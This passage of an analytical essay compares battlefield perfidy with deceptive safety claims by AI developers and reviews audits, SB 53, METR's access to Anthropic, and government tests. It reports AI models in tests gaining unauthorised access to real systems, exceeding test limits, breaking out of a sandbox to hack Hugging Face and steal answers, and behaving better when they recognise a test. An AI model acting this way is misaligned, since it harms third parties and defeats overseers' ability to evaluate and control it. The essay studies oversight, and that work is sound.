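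Morrow predicted that first violations would tend to come early in a war, and that if they came late, the winning side would be more likely to commit them. Chilton says the evidence supported Morrow's hypotheses, although he found it hard to follow exactly how Morrow tested them. Early violations are more consistent with a state that never meant to comply than with one that slowly lost trust in its enemy. They may also do more damage, since soldiers still have little experience of the enemy.

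Geoffrey Wallace's study of prisoner abuse in wars between states from 1898 to 2003, *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, puts more weight on the kind of state and the kind of war. He argues that democracies treat prisoners better because of their norms and domestic institutions, while states in long wars of attrition or wars to conquer territory are much more likely to abuse them. These factors would affect how prisoners are treated even if no soldier ever faked a surrender. Long wars also give soldiers more opportunities to fake one, so false surrenders and abuse could be correlated simply because both are more common in long wars.

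Neither dataset can isolate the effect of one false surrender. In one war, soldiers might fake a surrender on the first day, and the enemy might respond by killing prisoners. In another, one side might kill prisoners from the start, and soldiers on the other side might later fake surrenders because they think a real one would get them killed anyway. If both sides in each war end up with poor ratings on prisoners, the data cannot show whether the false surrenders led to the killing of prisoners or resulted from it.

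Ratings of whole states can also hide what happens in small units. If a platoon kills 20 prisoners after a false surrender while its army takes 20,000 elsewhere, the killings hardly change the army's overall record. And when violations by two sides rise together, the sides may be retaliating against each other or reacting to the same thing, such as the war becoming more desperate. Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, acknowledges that violations by individuals make it harder to tell what a state intended.

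A better test would compare similar units in the same army, some that had heard of a false surrender and some that had not. Researchers would have to count the surrenders each unit refused as well as those it accepted. Refusals are much harder to count, because the people who could report them are often dead and their killers have good reason to keep quiet.

### Surrender after a known fake

The First World War offers a rough version of this test, because British and Canadian troops on the Western Front believed from the beginning that Germans faked surrenders. On 23 September 1914, a British sergeant wrote in his diary about "the old white flag trick". That November, a British soldier shot a German who had dropped his wire-cutters and made a friendly gesture, and cited an earlier white flag incident as his reason. The British had extended their suspicion from one group of Germans to another,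 as premise 2 predicts, and a man died as a result, as premise 3 predicts. However, the earlier incident may have been only an excuse.

The damage could be severe. Near the French village of Cagnicourt in September 1918, two German machine-gunners stood up with their hands raised, and someone shot dead the Canadian lieutenant who rose to accept their surrender. His men killed the crews of two machine guns and then many other Germans who were coming from the village to surrender. This second group had apparently done nothing except try to surrender. It is unclear whether the Canadians killed them out of suspicion or rage, but revenge seems to have been the main motive when ordinary British and Canadian soldiers killed prisoners.

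Yet the practice of surrender survived. The British could not have taken 500,000 German prisoners if the reports of 1914 had stopped their troops from accepting surrenders on that front. Nearly all the known British and Canadian orders to take no prisoners date from the eve of the Battle of the Somme in mid-1916 or later, almost two years after the first reports of white flag tricks. The earliest known order, from May 1915, was a response to German gas attacks. If one false surrender had permanently destroyed trust, refusals to take prisoners should have become general in 1914 and stayed that way, but they peaked during particular offensives.

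Other wars offer similar evidence. The Coalition took large numbers of Iraqi prisoners after Khafji. In Ireland, the two sides agreed a truce in July 1921, less than eight months after Kilmichael, and signed a treaty that December, even though each had accused the other of treachery. Ukraine kept taking Russian prisoners after Makiivka, and the two governments continued to exchange prisoners.

Captors can also make a surrender less dangerous to accept. VOA describes a procedure that a Ukrainian official published in October 2022, before Makiivka. The person surrendering first lies down with outstretched arms, and soldiers then search him for weapons, tie his hands and blindfold him. Surrenders that commanders arrange in advance depend even less on trusting a stranger's signal. The United Nations interviewed 203 Ukrainians whom Russia had captured and later released, 136 of whom had surrendered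 after negotiations between the two sides. The UN documented no significant violations during the capture of people who surrendered in this way. The interviews leave out anyone who died or was still in captivity, but they suggest that captors' restraint need not depend only on a white flag.

Watts's claim that one act of perfidy can do permanent damage is therefore possible but poorly supported. There is better evidence that a false surrender, or even a rumour of one, can get people killed when they surrender honestly nearby or soon afterwards. Lasting damage seems to require much more, such as repeated fakes, existing hatred, abuse of prisoners or commanders who want no prisoners. The Pacific war had most of these, and even there the damage was not permanent. After Japan's defeat in August 1945, the Allies accepted the surrender of very large numbers of its soldiers.

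## What AI testing and disclosure arrangements take on trust

A Ukrainian soldier who follows the surrender procedure of October 2022 relies on a prisoner's good faith only until he has searched the prisoner for weapons. Premise 4 compares safety statements to signs of surrender, and the comparison is closest where outsiders have no similar way to check an AI developer's claims. Some arrangements let outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, while others let them read internal documents or run the model themselves.

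### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into computer systems, to let third parties assess their work, and to have an independent board committee review their progress.

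The accord had no dates until 3 December, when company leaders met the chairs of the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

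Anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has announced an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor can see anything important. The list of deadlines does not specify what auditors may look at, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has found anything. Until the auditors report, everyone else has to trust the company's claim that its controls exist and work.

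The accord has no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", while President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. A company that lied to customers about its audit could still face legal action under general laws against fraud and deception, but not for breaking the accord itself.

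### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The Biden administration obtained similar promises from fifteen companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and reporting publicly on safety. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

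In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if the researchers found enough of its own public documentation to show that it had done what it promised. They used material available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

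The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, the equivalent of 25 indicators out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, not honesty, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company would get full marks for publishing a convincing description of a security programme that doesn't exist, and zero for excellent security whose details it kept secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. Some promises were also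 a poor fit for some signatories, since a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights to protect.

The study shows that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could confirm very little. Even where a company scored a point, the evidence was what the company had said about itself. The 2026 accord improves on this by setting dates and requiring auditors, but whether it reduces the need for trust depends on what the auditors can see and publish.

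### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

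Some information goes to the state rather than the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

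The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

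A fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the main requirements cover, although bad publicity could cost a company much more. Detection is the bigger problem, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit and no inspector routinely compares a developer's published framework with what its staff do. Developers may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. If a company lies competently, the state will probably learn of it only through an employee, so the Act's protection for whistleblowers is important. Readers of a framework therefore still rely on the developer's word, although they know that a lie could cost the developer money if someone exposed it.

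A developer can also obey the law by promising less. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on catastrophic risks and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could report its compliance truthfully while saying little about the danger from internal use, which many readers care about. Vague promises also lead to disputes, such as the one over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

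### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review in October 2026 of one part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from tests, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its assessment covers the important dangers. Anthropic also lists reasons why it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it thinks.

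Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument supported its conclusion and whether the public version left out anything important. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not check the internal version against the underlying records, so they would probably not have known if Anthropic had misdescribed a test result.

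Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the company's safeguards or training.

This reason depends less on Anthropic's honesty than the others do. Outsiders can test what a released model can do and see what its users achieve with it, whereas they learn about internal monitoring mostly from the company. The reason is less reassuring for unreleased models, and it will no longer apply if models become capable enough.

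In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because the conclusion was supported by its own tests and by the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". There is no sign that the miscount was deliberate, but a reader who saw only the summary could not have found it.

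Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The right still affects how readers should interpret favourable reviews in general, because if a company can suppress unfavourable reviews, the public may see only favourable ones, even when the published reviews are honest.

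### METR's access inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team roughly the same access as employees. It did this because it wanted outsiders to understand its systems as well as it did, but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of that information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

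*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, quotes the terms. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

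The new access should make lying to METR more difficult, since METR could check Anthropic's statements by using internal tools and talking to staff. It also helps uncover honest mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some relevant records, which the company discovered only in August while gathering material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might not have corrected the original count if it had not been preparing to show its evidence to METR.

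The limits became clear on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, much more than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know about these removals only because METR had the right to disclose them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

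A second METR document from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what readers of the public version could miss. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote. In public, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. In private, it gave a best estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic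 had.

METR's access also moves some of the public's trust from Anthropic to METR. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, accepts this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to see enough evidence to form their own views. She also thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, which would include evaluators working inside the company.

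*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic published its terms, concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is evidence against simple capture. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. METR can complain in public, which will work only while Anthropic cares about the complaint.

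Other developers have allowed some access too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies.

### Testing by governments

Governments can rely much less on company documents if they run a model themselves. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, and none of the dated commitments under the 2026 accord requires a company to submit a model to the government before releasing it. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and over which Congress is deadlocked.

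The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models with developers' cooperation. In one set of tests, it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which it no longer does in such tests. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and both organisations published separate investigations in October.

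The finding that Anthropic's model had misbehaved was embarrassing for the company, and it came from people who had watched the model act, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for it. But the finding is narrow, because Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off and the tests could not show how well they work. A government that tests a model before release also has to trust that the model does not behave better because it has recognised the test. It must also trust that the developer has supplied the version it will sell, unless it can compare the two. If the results are bad, a government without the power to block a release can only publish them, warn people or try to persuade the company to wait.

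The first half of premise 4 is therefore mostly right about the White House commitments and SB 53, where outsiders depend on what companies tell them. It is less accurate about METR's work and least accurate about government tests. The table ranks the arrangements by how much outsiders can check without relying on the developer's word, not by how useful they are. METR's team at Anthropic can investigate many more questions than a government test of one ability covers, but it relies more on the company's records.

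| Arrangement, from mostly trust to mostly verification | Who promises what | Who checks, and what they can see | What others must believe | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies promise testing, security and public reporting | No official monitor; researchers see what companies publish | That companies do what they describe | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, auditors and board reviews | Auditors whom the companies hire; the deadlines do not specify their access | That the controls work, at least until auditors report | No penalty under the accord |
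| SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks | California receives incident reports and risk summaries; no routine audit | That published statements match what staff do | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state finds out |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic lets METR read its internal risk report | METR sees the report but not the records behind it | That the internal report is accurate and complete | METR can object, but Anthropic may veto publication |
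| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic promises roughly the access of employees | Six METR staff see internal tools and talk to employees | That company records are complete and METR is honest about what it cannot show | METR can object publicly; Anthropic can end the access |
| Government testing | Developers agree to supply models | Government testers see what the model does in their tests | That the model is the version on sale and behaves the same way outside tests | Bad publicity; no automatic bar on release |

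## What counts as deceptive safety signalling

A developer can mislead outsiders who have to take its word by making false safety claims, but it can also fall short of its claims without trying to deceive anyone. The law of war distinguishes perfidy from other deception and from honest error, and most of the elements it uses to do so also apply to AI developers.

### The elements of perfidy, carried over

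A developer engages in deceptive safety signalling when, for its own advantage, it makes a statement or display about safety that it knows to be false or misleading, intending others to believe it and rely on it.

A soldier who raises a white flag invites the enemy to rely on it. A developer does something similar when it publishes test results, reports that it followed its safety framework, or gives a model to an outside evaluator. It could deceive the evaluator without making a false statement, by supplying a better-behaved version of the model than the one it sells. The developer's invitation is weaker than the soldier's, though, because the law requires the enemy to honour a real surrender but doesn't require anyone to believe a safety report.

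Safety here covers how dangerous a model is, how the developer tested it, what safeguards exist and whether the developer has followed its own rules. A company that exaggerates how well its model writes code may be deceiving customers, but it is not abusing the trust that supports safety testing. Some claims about a model's ability are also safety claims. If a developer says that its model can't work for long without human direction, it is giving a reason to think the model is safe.

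Safety signalling is deceptive only if the developer knows that it conveys something false or misleading. A true statement counts if the developer chose it to leave a false impression. Statements that mislead through carelessness do not count, so this definition is narrower than SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

Companies hope to gain from nearly everything they publish, so requiring that a deceptive claim be made for advantage rules out little. It matters more whom they mean to deceive. A developer that exaggerates its security to deter thieves is using something like a ruse of war, since thieves should expect it to mislead them. If it knows that regulators will rely on the same claim, it is also deceiving the regulators.

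Unlike Article 37, this definition covers deception whether or not it causes harm, because an exposed lie about one safety test can make outsiders distrust the next.

### Near neighbours

Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested its new model for help with making biological weapons and found no serious danger. If the developer knows that the experts received a weaker model, the announcement is deceptive. If an employee sent the wrong model by accident and nobody noticed, the announcement is an honest mistake. It becomes deceptive if the developer discovers the error and keeps repeating the claim. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so outsiders can receive a false signal even when the developer is honest.

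Selective disclosure is harder to classify. If the experts ran two tests and the developer publishes only the reassuring one, the announcement may be entirely true, but it is still deceptive if the developer left out the other test to stop readers from worrying. A developer that withholds dangerous details and tells readers so is not deceiving them. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research, which sounded more certain than its private estimate, falls somewhere between these two cases.

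Promises concern the future, so a developer can break one without having lied. Suppose a developer promised last year to have outside experts test every model, then releases one untested. It has deceived people only if it never meant to keep the promise, or if it decided to abandon the promise and let others go on relying on it. If it announces before the release that it will no longer use outside experts, it has openly revised the promise. People who relied on the old promise may feel betrayed, but they know it no longer applies.

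A developer and its readers can honestly understand an ambiguous text in different ways. For example, the developer may write that experts tested "the model" and mean an early version, while readers assume it means the final one. But a developer can also choose vague words so that readers expect more than it plans to do.

Ordinary boasting, such as calling a model "our safest yet", is usually too vague to affect a specific decision. The claim comes closer to deception if the developer has test results showing that an earlier model was safer.

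### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, that models with this rating have safeguards against misalignment when staff use them on a large scale inside the company.

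The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and might therefore have broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the safety report that accompanied the release, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

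The framework's wording gives each side some support. The list of required safeguards makes no exception for models that lack autonomy. But the next column of the same table describes the risk that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it does not need a safeguard where the risk doesn't arise. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

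However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, found the same passage hard to interpret ten months before the dispute. It said that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the safeguards, but that autonomy might turn out to be the crucial condition. It also called OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so its writer had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for the company. The commentary is good evidence that the ambiguity was real, rather than something OpenAI made up in 2026.

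OpenAI's claim about the model is weaker than its claim about the text. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not meet the standard for a formal safeguards report. Even under the stricter reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model was safe because it lacked autonomy, but it would have needed better tests to be convincing.

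Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is activating the safeguards for a High rating, but doesn't qualify this until page 29. A reader who stopped at the introduction could have got the wrong idea. Still, on the day it released the model, OpenAI published the facts that its critics used against it, which counts against the charge of deception. The better-supported complaint is that OpenAI wrote an unclear rule and then interpreted it in its own favour. In February, the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

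The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The hack makes OpenAI's February defence very hard to apply to the newer models, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

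Some experts thought these models had also reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt further development under the framework until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the wording of this threshold is also open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after it finished its review.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

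Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that each level of model ability would require. They implied that Anthropic would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

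Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger future protections into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

Anthropic announced these changes and explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to put the most demanding safeguards in place alone. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If a company must pause once it declares a model dangerous, it has a strong reason to declare the model safe. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable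 judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict promise can encourage deceptive safety signalling, and openly weakening the promise can reduce the temptation.

Much of the criticism concerns what Anthropic had let people believe beforehand. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says the change broke a promise that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what.

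The policy's text had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and from the second version onwards a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky nevertheless accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what others did, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic failed to correct it.

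Version 3.0 is an openly revised promise. It is harder to say whether the earlier versions were deceptive. They would be if Anthropic knew that outsiders had misunderstood the commitment and chose not to correct them because the misunderstanding was useful, for example in recruiting people who cared about safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether the company benefited from how people reacted to its promises.

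Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so at least one influential person inside Anthropic doubted the commitment while outsiders still relied on it. But this doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to make the change, and the employees who called the policy binding may have believed it was. If so, they gave outsiders a false impression without lying.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

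In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The model on the leaderboard was an unreleased experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and changed its own rules. The released version later ranked far lower.

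Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Its announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version". Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Meta knew which version it had submitted, people use the leaderboard to choose between models, and a high rank is good publicity. The note in the announcement is Meta's best defence against the charge of deception, although readers could easily have missed it or not seen why it mattered. But the votes measured how much people liked the answers, not whether the model was dangerous, so the case falls outside the definition of deceptive safety signalling. The same method would work in safety evaluations, where a developer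 could send evaluators an unusually cautious variant and sell a different one, much as Volkswagen sold cars whose software reduced emissions only during tests.

### The wider pattern

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on safety. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

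The Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. It also reported that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

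Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, since anyone can compare the old and new policies. But it shows that companies now promise less, not that they lied. The grades don't measure honesty either. DeepSeek got an F on safety frameworks without having published one that it could break.

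Gallagher describes two cases that come closer to deception. In the first, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. If the framework made no such exception, xAI broke its promise. The short interval suggests that xAI may have known when it published the rule that the model would exceed the limit.

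The other case depends on a factual statement by Google. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about such evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

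A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model from the start. If so, Google gave a false answer to a direct question about safety testing, which would fit the full definition better than anything in the Codex dispute. But the release date does not prove which model Deep Think was using, and the spokesperson may have passed on wrong information in good faith.

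### Why intent is hard to prove

The evidence on Codex, Grok and Deep Think supports at most an allegation of deceptive safety signalling, because in each case it does not prove that anyone at the company knowingly misled others.

The people who know what an AI developer intended can still be questioned, unlike the men killed at Makiivka, but they may owe the company confidentiality, and the company holds the relevant messages. Lawsuits, such as those US states have brought over safety claims, can force companies to hand over records, but they take a long time and may settle before the public sees anything.

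A company's knowledge is also spread across its staff. The researcher who ran a test may know that the result is weak, while the person who summarises it for the public does not. The summary can then mislead readers even though nobody meant to deceive them. To prove deception, an investigator would have to show that someone who understood the problem approved the summary anyway.

A pattern of errors that make a company's models look safer is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because staff tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, so the honest errors that survive will mostly be in the company's favour. Suppose that five errors come to light in a company's safety reports and that all five made its models look safer. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. If 80% of the surviving honest errors favour the company,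 the chance is about 1 in 3.

Developers also write the rules others judge them by, so they can often offer an innocent reading of an awkward passage. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle a dispute over that reading before a company releases a model.

### Whether trust depends on intent

Someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's next safety report mainly wants to know if it will be accurate. A company whose reports are wrong a third of the time is an unreliable source whether the errors are lies or mistakes. Intent still matters, because a company that lied about one test may be hiding problems with others, while one that made an honest mistake has reason to look for similar mistakes and correct them.

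The reaction to Anthropic's revision suggests that a gap between what a developer says and what it does can reduce trust even without proof that it intended to deceive. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in the company's commitments even though it had announced and explained the change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that the retreat from pause pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", a criticism that could apply even if no one had lied.

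Openness seems to have limited the damage. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it, partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep. The critic who recalled conversations with Anthropic's employees had no complaint about Karnofsky's own statements, because Karnofsky had written about escape clauses from early on. The critic compared each person's words with what happened later, without needing to judge whether the others had meant to deceive.

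These are the reactions of a few people who follow AI policy closely, and some of them already distrusted Anthropic. A better test would be to describe the same abandoned safety promise to similar readers, telling half that the company never meant to keep it and half that circumstances had changed, and then ask how far they would trust the company's next report. If both groups lost about the same amount of trust, premise 2 would have to cover more than deception, because an honest developer that promised too much could do the same damage as one that lied.

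## Whether one deceiver lowers trust in the rest of the group

A developer caught lying about safety will lose some trust. Premise 2 is that this loss will spill over to competitors that did nothing wrong. Researchers can rarely measure such spillover in wars, but they have measured it among carmakers, health workers and chemical companies.

### How one bad year can ruin a group's name

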